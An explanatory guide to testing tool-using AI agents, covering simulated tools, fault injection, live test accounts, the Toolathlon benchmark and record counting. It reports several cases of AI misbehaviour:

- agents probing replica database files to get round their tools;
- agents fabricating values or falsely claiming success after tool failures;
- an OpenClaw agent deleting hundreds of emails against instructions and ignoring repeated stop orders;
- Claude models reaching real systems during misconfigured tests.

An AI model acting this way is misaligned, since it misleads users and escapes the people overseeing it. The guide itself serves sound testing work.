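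An agent can also read the answers directly from a replica's database if the files are left unprotected. Agents in ClawsBench searched the machine for settings and tried to open the database files. File permissions stopped every attempt in 7,224 runs, but a tester who leaves the files readable may be scoring an agent that bypassed the tools.

### The case for and against simulation

Developers mostly build simulators because real services are difficult to test with. Zhang and colleagues point to fees, rate limits and actions that are hard to undo, such as an email sent by mistake. Laskar and colleagues add that production tools often have no isolated test environment, so a test could alter real customers' data. Personal apps also raise privacy problems, because researchers can't publish anyone's actual messages. MCP-Persona fills its accounts with generated data and cleaned-up public posts,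 and replaces details such as phone numbers with fake ones.

Repeatability may be the strongest argument for simulated tools. Weather, stock prices and search results change from day to day, so an answer that is correct on Monday can be wrong on Tuesday. A simulated mailbox can start every run from the same snapshot, so a tester can compare two versions of an agent on the same data and repeat each task often enough to tell a real improvement from luck.

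The savings require a large upfront expense. Firefly cost about $47,000 in model use, although that covered more than 5,000 tasks as well as the recordings. Replicas also go out of date when the real service changes. Li and colleagues made or refreshed all their recordings within two weeks of testing the agents, and a team that keeps a replica for a year would have to repeat that work.

The more serious objection is that simulators leave out some of the conditions agents face in real services. The ClawsBench replicas have no rate limits, no delays and no other users changing the same records. An agent that works well there may still fail when Gmail slows it down or a colleague deletes a message halfway through the task. Builders can add faults, but only the ones they think of. Extra realism may not always be worth the effort, though. Li and colleagues say they cannot confirm whether simpler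 replicas would have produced different scores.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics, in which the gap is an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. An agent that completes 80% of tasks in a simulated mailbox and 65% in a real one would have a gap of 15 points. They trace the gap to differences in what the agent sees, which actions it can take, how the environment responds and what counts as success. In real use, for example, users write in many languages, tool lists contain near-duplicates, services time out, and users care about cost and delay as well as the right answer.

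None of the papers on the simulators above gives scores for the same agents on the same tasks with both simulated tools and the live service. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the scores from ClawsBench, MCP-Persona and Dialpad's benchmark come from simulated tools, and nobody can convert them into success rates on real accounts.

Gecko's evaluation comes closest. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether GPT-4o's solutions succeeded, once with replies from "real" tools and once with Gecko's simulated replies. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful solutions with the real tools and 91.3% with the simulated ones, and 87.5% of the failed solutions with either. However, the "real" tools were the benchmark's own coded tools, and the experiment measured the judge's accuracy, not how the agent's success rate changed.

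Firefly offers indirect evidence that training in a simulator can improve performance with real tools. After this training, the small model's score rose from 40% to 60% on file tasks in MCPMark, a separate benchmark that runs actual MCP servers. Because the tasks and tools were different, this result shows that the training helped but doesn't show that the two environments give equal scores.

Fidelity figures for single interactions don't measure fidelity over a whole task. If a task took ten interactions and the simulator matched the real tool in 94% of them, independently each time, the chance that all ten matched would be only 54%. The mismatches would also vary in their effect on the outcome, from making no difference to ruining it.

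A team can measure the gap between simulated and live results for its own agent. For an email agent, it would load the same messages into a simulated mailbox and a live test account, run the same tasks several times in each, and compare the results task by task. Comparing only the averages can mislead, because the simulator's errors may cancel out. For example, a simulator might make some tasks too hard by wrongly rejecting searches and others too easy by never imposing a rate limit.

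### Choosing among the three

Replay suits an agent that only reads data and makes fairly predictable calls. The recordings should include errors and every page of long results. The tester should log each call that matches no recording and keep those runs separate from the agent's own failures. If a third of the calls have no match, as in Firefly, the simulator needs more recordings or a different design.

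A coded replica is the better choice if the agent changes records or if a state check decides the score. It needs only the operations the agent uses and enough data to reach the service's limits. For the mailbox assistant, the replica needs 240 matching messages, pages of 100 and labels that persist. The *EnvSimBench* results are a good reason not to have a language model track this state.

Invented replies are useful early on, when a team wants to see whether an agent picks sensible tools from a long list, or when the team has no access to the real service. They are a poor basis for exact counts or for claims about what the agent changed. Scoring is also harder, because another language model often does it. In Laskar and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 34% to 59% depending on which of five models judged it.

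Combining methods often works better than using one. Code can store a simulated mailbox's messages and labels while a language model writes only the free text, such as a client's answer to an email. Zhang and colleagues also suggest letting the agent read from the real service while Gecko simulates any action that would change it. This keeps the data accurate without the risk of sending a real email by mistake. But if the agent labels a message in simulation and then looks it up in the real mailbox, the label will be missing unless the simulator adds its changes to the data the mailbox returns.

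## Making tools fail on purpose

If a simulated mailbox always works, testers can't see what the assistant does when Gmail times out or the wrapper loses half of the results. Real outages come at random, so testers cause failures themselves. Engineers call this fault injection and used it on ordinary software long before applying it to agents.

### Placing one fault in a run

The tester adds a layer of code between the agent and its tools. The layer passes most calls through but returns a faulty response to one the tester has chosen. When the mailbox assistant calls `search_messages`, for example, the layer might return a timeout error, or it might run the search and change "240 messages found" to "144 messages found".

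*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults by whether they come with an error and whether they last. The timeout comes with an error and is usually temporary, so a retry may fix it. If the tool no longer exists, the agent has to find another route or admit that it can't finish. The false count of 144 comes with no error, so the agent has no particular reason to search again, though a second search might return 240 and expose the conflict.

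Kraishan injected one fault per run, on the first suitable call after a preset step. Later calls worked normally, so the agent had a chance to recover. The false replies changed what the agent saw but not the records behind the tool. If the injected faults had also changed the records, a final check of those records could not have distinguished the agent's mistakes from the damage done by the test.

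The layer that injects faults needs its own test. Kraishan's test confirmed that the layer never fired in fault-free runs, fired exactly once in each of the others, and produced the same fault from the same inputs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* describes an injector for MCP tools that tags its false responses with a fault header. The header makes the logs easier to sort, but it must not appear in the model's input.

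A planned fault may also fail to reach the agent. Kraishan's missing tools and renamed parameters took effect only if the agent called the affected tool, which happened in 71% and 74% of trials, and Kraishan excluded the rest. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) kept all 2,100 runs with a planned fault, including 118 in which the fault never occurred, so its results probably understate the effect of a fault that does reach the agent.

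For each run, the tester should answer four questions separately:

- Did the agent notice that something was wrong?
- Did it then try something else, or just repeat the failed call?
- Did the records end up as they should?
- Was the final report true?

A single pass-or-fail score would not distinguish an agent that missed the fault from one that detected it but had no other way to complete the task. The tester also needs runs of the same tasks without faults, because otherwise an agent that reports a fault in every result would get a perfect score for detection.

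### What agents notice

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Three of the four faults made the call fail visibly: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth silently changed a returned value, for instance by shifting a number by 20% to 60%. A language model that was not told which trials contained faults judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

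Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The rates for the three faults that produced explicit errors were within a percentage point of each other, although these faults call for different responses, so agents were probably reacting to the error message itself. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the reports in the 58.8% may be ones they would have made anyway.

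Noticing a fault did not clearly help agents recover from it. Even fault-free runs did not always end with the same records, and compared with them, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan measured recovery by the state of the records, which misses an agent that repeats a wrong count from a tool to the user, because the records don't change. A tester who checked only the mailbox would likewise pass the assistant that reported 144 messages.

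Agents also differ in whether they see evidence of the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked changes to airline reservations while the tool still returned "success". Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those runs the agent never saw the unchanged reservation, in 27 it saw it only afterwards, and in 17 it disregarded evidence it already had. Not looking in time, the problem in 84 of the 101 runs, is easier to fix than disregarding evidence. When the researchers removed a cue to re-read the reservation, reliance on the false confirmation rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

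Half of Kraishan's models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they act. They treated tool results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The difference was clearest in the Qwen pair, and three pairs are too few to support a general rule.

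By contrast, two other studies found that reasoning helped. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabricated answers rose by 8.3 points when they removed the agents' written reasoning. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that two Qwen models repeated fewer plausible but false results with thinking turned on.

Differences in what the studies measured may explain part of their disagreement. Kraishan scored what agents wrote after the fault, so an agent that detected the fault without reporting it counted as having missed it. Yang and colleagues found many such cases. When the two Qwen reasoning models repeated a false result from a code tool, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time. Across 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning.

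Kraishan also tried adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check briefly after each call whether the result was what it expected. In 480 trials with two Claude models, the rate at which agents detected faults rose by 0.6 percentage points for one model and 2.5 for the other, both within chance. For silent faults, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### What agents report when a tool returns nothing usable

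*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent tells the user after a failed lookup. Its 1,024 items cover 16 fictional internal systems and eight types of failure. Each item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply. The model has to call the tool, but every call, including retries, returns the same unusable reply, so the only correct response is to report the failure.

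In one example, the user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns the status "ok" with "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. The researchers sort responses under four labels:

- An honest report gives no balance and explains that the account service returned something unreadable.
- An unfaithful refusal claims that the agent cannot access balances, which is false because the tool exists for that purpose.
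- A hedged answer passes on "#Zx!!" with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication gives an invented balance, such as $4,182.30, or presents "#Zx!!" as the balance without a warning.

They count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Some items asked for something the tool was never meant to provide, so a refusal could be truthful. The main results therefore use the other 688 items. Under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, almost all of them fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

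| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---:|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A reply without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

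Each row covers 86 items, so the zeros come from 172 responses and leave room for a true rate of up to about 2%.

Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern with real files and databases. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs in which a tool returned only part of the data. When the operating system denied access to a file, they fabricated in 15.3% and admitted failure in 78.1%. One agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The mailbox assistant makes the same mistake when it counts one page of messages. When the researchers injected the fault at the same point and varied only the reply, misleading partial data still caused far more fabrication than a denial.

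Unfaithful refusals were rare in these tests, but the wording of a prompt can encourage them. When Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, added standard language about privacy and data security to the prompts of four older models, invented policy excuses rose from 0.25% to 3.95% of responses. An operator who reads such an excuse may believe it and never look for the broken tool.

Singh's main result, that 56.6% of responses fabricated something, is harder to interpret. In one of the four failure types, the tool returned an empty list with a success code, and an answer such as "no transactions found" counted as a fabrication. A working service would return the same thing if there were no transactions, so the agent could not tell the failure from a correct empty result.

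### The status line and its limits

Sethi and colleagues then added what they describe as a single-sentence instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, choosing FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. On the same items, 92 responses improved and one got worse.

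The instruction also worked when the researchers appended it to the prompts that come with three agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on held-out domains. Software can read the status line too, so a harness could stop a failed lookup before it reaches the user.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that every tool call failed. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, so the test can't measure how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result. The instruction also names most of the benchmark's failure types, and it may work less well on types it doesn't list.

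The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is old by late 2026. The three other models tested are also older, though they showed effects in the same direction. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, comes from the same family as the main model and may favour responses that resemble its own. One person checked the judge's labels on a sample of only 30 items.

### When the user presses for an answer

Users in that benchmark only asked for a value, whereas Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested what happens when users pressure the model. Each of their 100 tasks shows the model a request and a visibly failed tool call, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. A fifth of the requests are neutral. In the rest, the user expects a particular answer, stresses urgency, forces a choice or asks the model to conceal the failure.

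Six models answered under three prompts, and people scored all 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed that the blocked action or task had succeeded. In the first three models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 85.0% when the user forced a choice and close to zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests. Forced choices made up a fifth of the tasks but accounted for 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in those models' overall rate.

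The near-zero result for neutral requests fits the zeros that Sethi and colleagues found for explicit errors. An explicit error seems to be enough when the user just wants information, but not when the user demands an answer regardless. However, the tasks also differed between the kinds of pressure, so the wording may not be the only cause.

An instruction to disclose failures reduced false claims to 9.3%. A structured prompt reduced them to 0.8% by requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models were not just refusing. This benchmark also lacks runs with working tools. The scorers could recognise the structured format, and the paper reports no second scoring to check their consistency.

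### Why one prompt failed and another worked

Kraishan's instruction to check each result made no measurable difference, while the status line removed almost all dishonest responses. The two prompts were tested on different kinds of fault. In most of Sethi and colleagues' items, the fault is obvious from the reply, such as "#Zx!!" in place of a bank balance. The model mainly needs to know what to do about it, and the status line gives it a permitted alternative to answering. Kraishan's silent faults look like ordinary results. To doubt a count of 144, an agent needs something to compare it with, such as an earlier search, and an instruction to check doesn't provide that.

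The studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan scored what the agent wrote in the middle of a longer task, under a prompt that told it to keep working toward the goal if a tool malfunctioned. Sethi and colleagues scored the final answer to a single question.

Another prompt told the model to verify the reply but gave it no failure state to declare, and the dishonest rate fell to 6.54%. Checking alone therefore helped when the fault was visible, but the status line helped considerably more.

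The results of Zhu, Ma and colleagues fit this explanation. In their prompt, they warned the agent that tools might return bad data and told it to stop and report any step it could not complete. The prompt raised the overall scores of all nine models they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under temporary silent faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, still below the 71.25% it achieved without faults. Many of those faults were physically impossible values or missing fields, which an agent can recognise without outside information.

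Neither Kraishan nor Sethi and colleagues tested the status line with a plausible wrong value. An agent that receives "144 messages found" would probably write OK, because the reply looks usable. A tester could check this by combining the status line with Kraishan's silent faults and including runs in which the tool works.

### The cost of distrust

A prompt that makes an agent more suspicious can also make it reject correct results. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests how models use tools that work. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the tool returns a value that conflicts with what the model has probably memorised, and the model should use the tool's value. The other 250 tasks need no tool. The benchmark's labels show whether a model skipped a necessary tool, ignored its result, added invented details or called a tool for no reason.

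The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used the tool correctly in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. It skipped the tool in 11.80% and ignored the result in 1.74%. Some models called tools unnecessarily, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 77.73% of the tasks that needed none. Models ignored results most often in finance, where Soni reports a median rate of 12.24%, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. This may be because models have memorized plausible share prices and sometimes use them instead of the ones the tool returns.

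Yang and colleagues score almost the same situation in the opposite way to Soni's test. They replaced facts in web search results with plausible false ones and counted it as a failure when a model repeated them, which happened 68.0% of the time on average. In both tests, the tool may return a different value from the one the model remembers. An agent that always trusts its tools will do well on Soni's test and badly on Yang's. To do well on both, it would have to judge each source, because it can't know today's share price from memory but may well know a historical fact.

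Yang and colleagues found this trade-off when they tested their own prompts on six models. An instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge reduced how often the models repeated false results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy when the results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%. An instruction to verify conflicts with further tool calls reduced repetition only to 70.0% but did not lower accuracy.

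### What to change in the tool

Even with a better prompt, the agent still has to work out that something failed, though the tool's own code often already has that information. Sethi and colleagues propose turning silent failures into explicit errors before the reply reaches the model. They did not test this change, but the difference between 0% and 45.3% is a strong reason to try it. If Gmail's reply contains a null, a placeholder or unreadable text where the wrapper needs data, the wrapper should report an error, as it would for an expired login, and say whether a retry could help. The results for denied access and forced choices show that some false reports will remain.

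Partial results need a clear label. The best fix for the mailbox tool is to fetch every page, but if that would take too long, the wrapper could return something like this:

```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "messages_found_so_far": 100,
  "more_available": true,
  "next_step": "Request the next page. Do not report 100 as the total."
}
```

Code can catch some wrong values that an agent would accept. Kraishan recommends validating results as they enter the agent's context. For instance, the wrapper could reject a message dated in May when the search was for March. This kind of check would not catch a wrong count of 144 messages, because that number is possible.

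Tools that change records need protection against lost replies. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, ran recorded model outputs through several versions of an agent's software while injecting crashes and repeated requests. The simpler versions carried out the same action more than once in 117 of 200 cases. The full version gave each action a fixed identifier so the target system could detect repeats, and it produced no duplicates. When Xu turned off the step that consults the target's records after a crash, the software still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine what had happened in any of 100 cases. A tool that sends email or books meetings therefore needs an identifier for each request and a way to look up its outcome.

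After changing a tool, the tester should inject the same fault again and run the same tasks with the tool working to check that good results still come back without an error.

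## Setting up a live run without doing harm

Simulated tools and injected faults cover only the problems somebody thought to build in. A live run adds the service's actual limits, delays and errors, but the agent's mistakes can also have real consequences. How much damage those mistakes can do depends mainly on which account the agent gets and what its login allows.

### Five kinds of live environment

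The safest choice is a seeded test account, which the tester fills with invented messages. Unlike a replica, it uses the real API, so the mailbox assistant has to handle Gmail's actual page limit and error messages. The tester also knows the correct answers, but the account contains only what the tester thought to include.

A copy of real data includes cases the tester would not have thought of. If the company copies the employee's mailbox into a test account, the agent has to handle a client who writes from three addresses, threads that people forwarded twice and ten years of newsletters. But the copy also puts private mail in a second place, and the harness sends that mail to the model provider as the agent reads it. A less obvious danger is that the agent's reply to a copied message will go to the actual client, because the addresses are real. The tester should replace the addresses or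 block outgoing mail.

Unlike a copy, a real account also changes while the agent is working in it. If the agent has read-only access to the employee's own mailbox, the tester can see what happens when new mail arrives between the first page of results and the second, or when a colleague moves a thread. A read-only login prevents the agent from deleting or sending anything through the mailbox, but the agent can still leak what it reads if it has another tool that sends data out, such as a web browser. Anyone can write to a real inbox, including someone who puts instructions for the agent in a message.

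A run with read-only access doesn't show what the agent would change. To see this, the tester can let the agent propose changes and have the harness hold each one until a person approves it. For example, if the agent manages an employee's real mailbox, the employee can see which messages it would delete before any are deleted. Holding changes disrupts longer tasks, though. If the agent proposes a new label, it can't file messages under that label until the employee approves it. A person with hundreds of proposals to approve may also stop reading them.

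The consequences of an action, including unplanned ones, appear only when the agent has full access. For instance, moving a meeting may notify every guest. Full access should begin with a few records and reversible changes, such as edits to labels.

This order of risk holds only if the setup is what the tester believes it is. For example, a seeded account may be more dangerous than read-only access to real mail if the machine it is on also stores the employee's real password.

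### A toy inbox and a real one

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described moving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could delete mail, from a toy inbox to a real one. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The workflow had worked on the toy inbox "for weeks", Yue wrote in another post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In the real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of emails without asking.

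Yue's screenshot shows that she ordered the agent to stop three times within about two minutes, the last time in capitals, while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes there.

The only explanation of the cause is Yue's own. She wrote that the real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a conversation that is getting too long for the model. She said the condensed version no longer contained the instruction to wait.

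If that is right, the toy inbox was too small. It presumably never held enough mail to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there were no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction, and a longer trial with the same inbox would not have helped. Adding a few thousand messages might have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

The cause of the incident is still partly unclear. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she wrote that she might have missed something. A log of the exact text the model received after compaction would show whether the instruction to wait was still there.

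Whatever the cause, the rule existed only as text in a conversation. A login without permission to delete mail, or an approval step in the harness's code, would have protected the inbox regardless of what was in the model's context. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had saved the rule to its memory, but that memory is also text, which a later conversation may omit or the model may fail to follow.

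### Preparing the account

The agent should have its own credentials, with only the permissions the task requires. Counting messages requires permission to read them, and labelling requires permission to change labels but not to send messages. If the service's permissions are too broad, the wrapper can block operations the task doesn't need, as long as the agent can't bypass it. Yue's agent worked through terminal commands, and an agent with a terminal can use any password or access token it finds on the machine, so the test machine should hold only the credentials for the test.

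In its guide to live tests, LangChain, which makes software for building agents, advises developers to load credentials from environment variables, which are settings stored outside the program's source code. This keeps a developer from publishing a password along with the code, but an agent that can run commands can usually still read the variables.

Next, a script fills the account and saves a list of everything it put there. The script should not use the wrapper under test, or a fault in the wrapper could affect both the mailbox and the list. For the question about March, the script would create 240 messages from the client and some near misses, such as a few messages from the client's accountant. Another near miss would be a message sent just before midnight on 31 March, because its month depends on the time zone. Gmail's API can insert a message directly into a mailbox with a chosen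 sender and date, so the client does not have to exist. The tester should then compare the account with the list, since some insertions may have failed.

The account also has to hold enough mail to reach the limits in the chain. With 240 matching messages, a wrapper that requests Gmail's maximum of 500 at a time and ignores the page token would still give the right answer. A second search with 600 matches would expose the error. The tester needs a task long enough to trigger compaction, and should check in the log that compaction happened. If the harness lets the tester lower the compaction threshold, a smaller mailbox will do.

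### Limits, logs and a stop control

Each run needs caps on tool calls, changes to records and spending. Fetching 240 messages in pages of 100 takes three calls, so a cap of 30 leaves ample room for extra calls. If the task is to label 240 messages, the wrapper could refuse to change more than 300. A cap of ten deletions would have saved most of Yue's mail. These caps belong in code, with a separate spending limit at the model provider in case the harness miscounts.

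LangChain also suggests saving money by capping the length of the model's output and using a smaller model for tests that check only tool calls and the structure of replies. A smaller model is enough to confirm that the login works, but not to test how the model the employee will use decides what to delete.

The log should contain the full text sent to the model at each step, along with every raw request to the service and every raw reply, saved before the wrapper shortens it. For the missing 140 messages, the page token in the raw reply would suggest that the wrapper was at fault. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it, and the logging software should remove passwords and access tokens before saving anything. LangChain describes a tool that records web traffic and replays it in later tests, so one careful live run can supply realistic replies for many cheaper tests.

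LangChain recommends checking the structure of an agent's response, such as the tools it called and the form of their arguments, because the wording varies between runs. The mailbox assistant would pass that check while wrongly reporting 100 messages. A live test therefore also has to compare the number with the correct count and, if the agent changed anything, check the final state.

A stop control must work without the model's cooperation. Yue's messages were only more text for the agent to process. A proper control ends the agent's process and revokes its credentials, and the tester can operate it from wherever they will be during the run. The tester needs to rehearse using it on the test account. They could ask the agent to label 1,000 messages, stop it partway and count how many labels appear after the stop. One or two may appear from calls already sent to Gmail.

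### Reset and isolation

If the "Q1 review" label from one run is still on the messages when the next begins, an agent that does nothing will pass. A reset script should clear the account, refill it and compare the result with the saved list. The script can't take back an email that has reached a stranger, so an agent that sends mail should be able to send it only to addresses the tester owns.

The last step before a run is to check that the agent can't reach anything outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic put the number of such incidents at four. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but telling a model this doesn't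 cut off its access. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

For the mailbox assistant, a tester can do this check from the machine where the agent will run, using the agent's own login. The tester tries to open an unrelated website, install a software package and send mail to an outside address that the tester controls, and all three attempts should fail. The agent needs Gmail and usually a model provider, so the network should allow only those connections. But a network rule that allows Gmail also allows email to anybody, so the wrapper needs its own list of permitted recipients. The tester should repeat the check whenever the set-up changes.

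### Toolathlon, a benchmark on real software

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) puts many of these steps into practice. Its benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools, most of them from MCP servers. In one task, the agent must find homework in an email inbox, run each student's Python file and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course management system. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest version counts.

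Some of the applications are the usual online services, including Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Notion. Others are open-source programs that the researchers run themselves. Email goes through a mail server called Poste.io instead of Gmail, and the online shop uses WooCommerce instead of Shopify. Li and colleagues explain that a realistic Gmail inbox would need a reset before every run and hundreds of Google accounts to act as senders. On their own mail server, a script can create dozens of accounts. This reproduces the size and mess of a real inbox but not Gmail's behaviour, so the email tasks can't show whether a wrapper ignores Gmail's page tokens.

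In the Toolathlon benchmark, 72 of the tasks start with prepared records or files. Each task runs in its own container, a closed-off software environment, so that parallel runs do not interfere with each other. After the run, a script written for that task compares the final state with the correct one. When the correct answer changes over time, as with a question about Nvidia's shareholders, the script looks up the current answer. EvalScope's *Toolathlon* guide allows testers to skip restarting the containers only while they debug a few tasks.

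The results support the advice about size. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to go through the work of more than ten developers and enter their tasks in Notion. Its table had 91 rows instead of 116. Depending on the model, roughly 15% to 35% of runs included a tool result too long to pass on whole, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. Li and colleagues note that such tasks are often logically simple, so other kinds of difficulty are a less likely explanation for the lower success rate.

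If a conversation outgrows the model's context limit and the model has not shortened it, Toolathlon's harness clears everything except the user's first request and a preview of the last ten turns. An instruction to wait for approval would survive if it came in that first request. Yue's instruction began "Check this inbox too", which suggests that it came later, so this rule might not have kept it.

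The benchmark does not test whether an agent waits for approval, because its standard prompt tells the agent to finish the task on its own, without asking for confirmation. A high score therefore does not justify giving an agent full access to a mailbox.

### Why the scores rose

When Li and colleagues released Toolathlon, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks on average over three runs and 20.4% in all three. Anthropic reports 80.6% and 73.1% on the same two measures for Claude Opus 5 in its July 2026 system card.

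In June 2026 Toolathlon's creators released Toolathlon-Verified, a revised version for which people had reviewed the prompts, correct answers and scoring scripts. LLM Stats' *Toolathlon* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.9%, apparently on the original version, while the public leaderboard for the revised version lists it at 76.2%. The two scores may come from different settings, but a 16-point gap for the same model suggests that part of the rise in scores since 2025 comes from repaired tests rather than better agents.

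Anthropic measured Opus 4.8 at 79.9% on the revised version with its own harness, compared with 76.2% on the leaderboard. It traced the difference to runs that produced no record of what the agent did. The leaderboard counts these as failures, and they made up 11 of its 324 runs. Excluding them raises the leaderboard score to about 79%. A tester should report such runs separately, because they may reflect a crash in the harness.

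### Flakiness, rate limits and cost

A flaky test gives different results even when nobody has changed the agent. Live services can cause this because their data changes. Anthropic replaced Toolathlon's live financial feeds with a saved snapshot and pinned the versions of the container images. This makes runs easier to compare, but they no longer test the agent against the live feeds. Some scoring faults remained, such as an expected answer that refers to a code repository by its old name. Anthropic argues that such faults affect all models equally. If so, comparisons between models are still fair, but every score is too low.

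Other benchmarks have needed similar repairs. A revision of Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks. In one, the instructions called for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, a different system. Pass rates rose most on tasks where earlier failures came from changes in outside software, unsuitable computing resources or instructions that did not match the tests. After the revision, no task remained unsolved. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks for similar reasons. When every agent fails a task, the tester should first check whether the task itself is faulty.

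Rate limits can interrupt the test as well as the agent. According to EvalScope, Toolathlon's public service runs one job at a time and usually returns error 503 when busy. Once a user's IP address has used 180 minutes of run time within 24 hours, the service allows it only three requests in that period and returns error 429 for any more. Teams can avoid the queue by hosting the service themselves, but must then set up the accounts, access tokens and local servers that the tasks need.

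If ten copies of the mailbox assistant share one test account, Gmail may slow them down in a way a single employee would never experience. The tester can give each copy its own account or run fewer copies at once.

For most models Li and colleagues tested, a Toolathlon task cost less than $1, so running all 108 tasks three times would have cost less than $324. One pass through the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 70 minutes with ten running in parallel. Preparing the tasks took much longer. Each task took a graduate student four to six hours to build, and each round of checking took about five more hours per task. At that rate, building all 108 tasks and checking them once takes roughly 1,000 to 1,200 hours, and a team that wants ten good tasks for its own mailbox agent would need about 90 to 110 hours.

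## Counting what a tool returns against what the system holds

A tester who has a prepared mailbox and a list of its contents can check the agent's answer and also find where any missing records were lost, by counting the records at every layer between the mailbox and the answer. This method suits tools that read data, but testing a tool that writes data requires a state check instead.

### Five counts for one question

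Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee asks how many messages the client sent in February, and the mailbox holds 137. The wrapper requests one page from Gmail, gets 100 entries, looks up the subject of each and returns 100 lines of 75 characters. The harness passes on only the first 6,000 characters of a tool result, which is enough for 80 lines, so the agent answers "80 messages".

| Where the tester counts | Messages | Share of the 137 | Share kept from the layer before |
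|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mailbox | 137 | 100% | |
| API reply | 100 | 73% | 73% |
| Wrapper output | 100 | 73% | 100% |
| Text the model saw | 80 | 58% | 80% |
| Final answer | 80 | 58% | 100% |

The count first drops between the mailbox and the API reply, so the tester starts there. The tester then needs the documentation to decide which side is at fault. In this case, the wrapper ignored Gmail's page token.

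The count drops again in the harness. If a developer repairs only the paging, the wrapper returns 137 lines, but the harness still cuts them to 80 and the answer stays the same. Someone who checked only the answer would think the repair had failed, so the tester should repeat all five counts after each repair. A unit test would probably miss both faults, because mocks tend to return short, tidy lists.

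For the API count, the tester adds up the entries in the raw replies across all pages. For the text count, the tester compares the exact text sent to the model with the wrapper's full output.

In a test account, the mailbox count comes from the tester's list of inserted messages. In a company's real account, an administrator may be able to get the count from Google Vault, a product for searching and preserving company data. According to Google's *Count query results*, an account with special privileges can use Vault to count the messages that match a Gmail query. This count bypasses the wrapper but still relies on Google's software.

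Typing the same search into Gmail's website can give different results from the API, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the wrapper is faulty. Google's *Searching for Messages* explains that the website also finds messages sent from a person's alias, a second address for the same account, and can search whole threads, while the API does neither.

A field called "total" may not give the full count either. *REST X-Total-Count header and @total_size count incorrect when paginated* (rouilj, 2023) reports that in Roundup, an issue tracker, the total in the API's reply counted only the records on the current page. A tester who compared that field with the number of records on the page would have missed the error, because the two numbers matched.

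Even a carefully prepared answer key can be wrong. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected the key for WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 office tasks. For some questions about the "last N days", the key used a cutoff that was one day too early. For a question about who had the fewest overdue tasks, it left out everyone who had none. When the tool and the reference count disagree, the tester should check a few of the disputed records before concluding that the tool is wrong.

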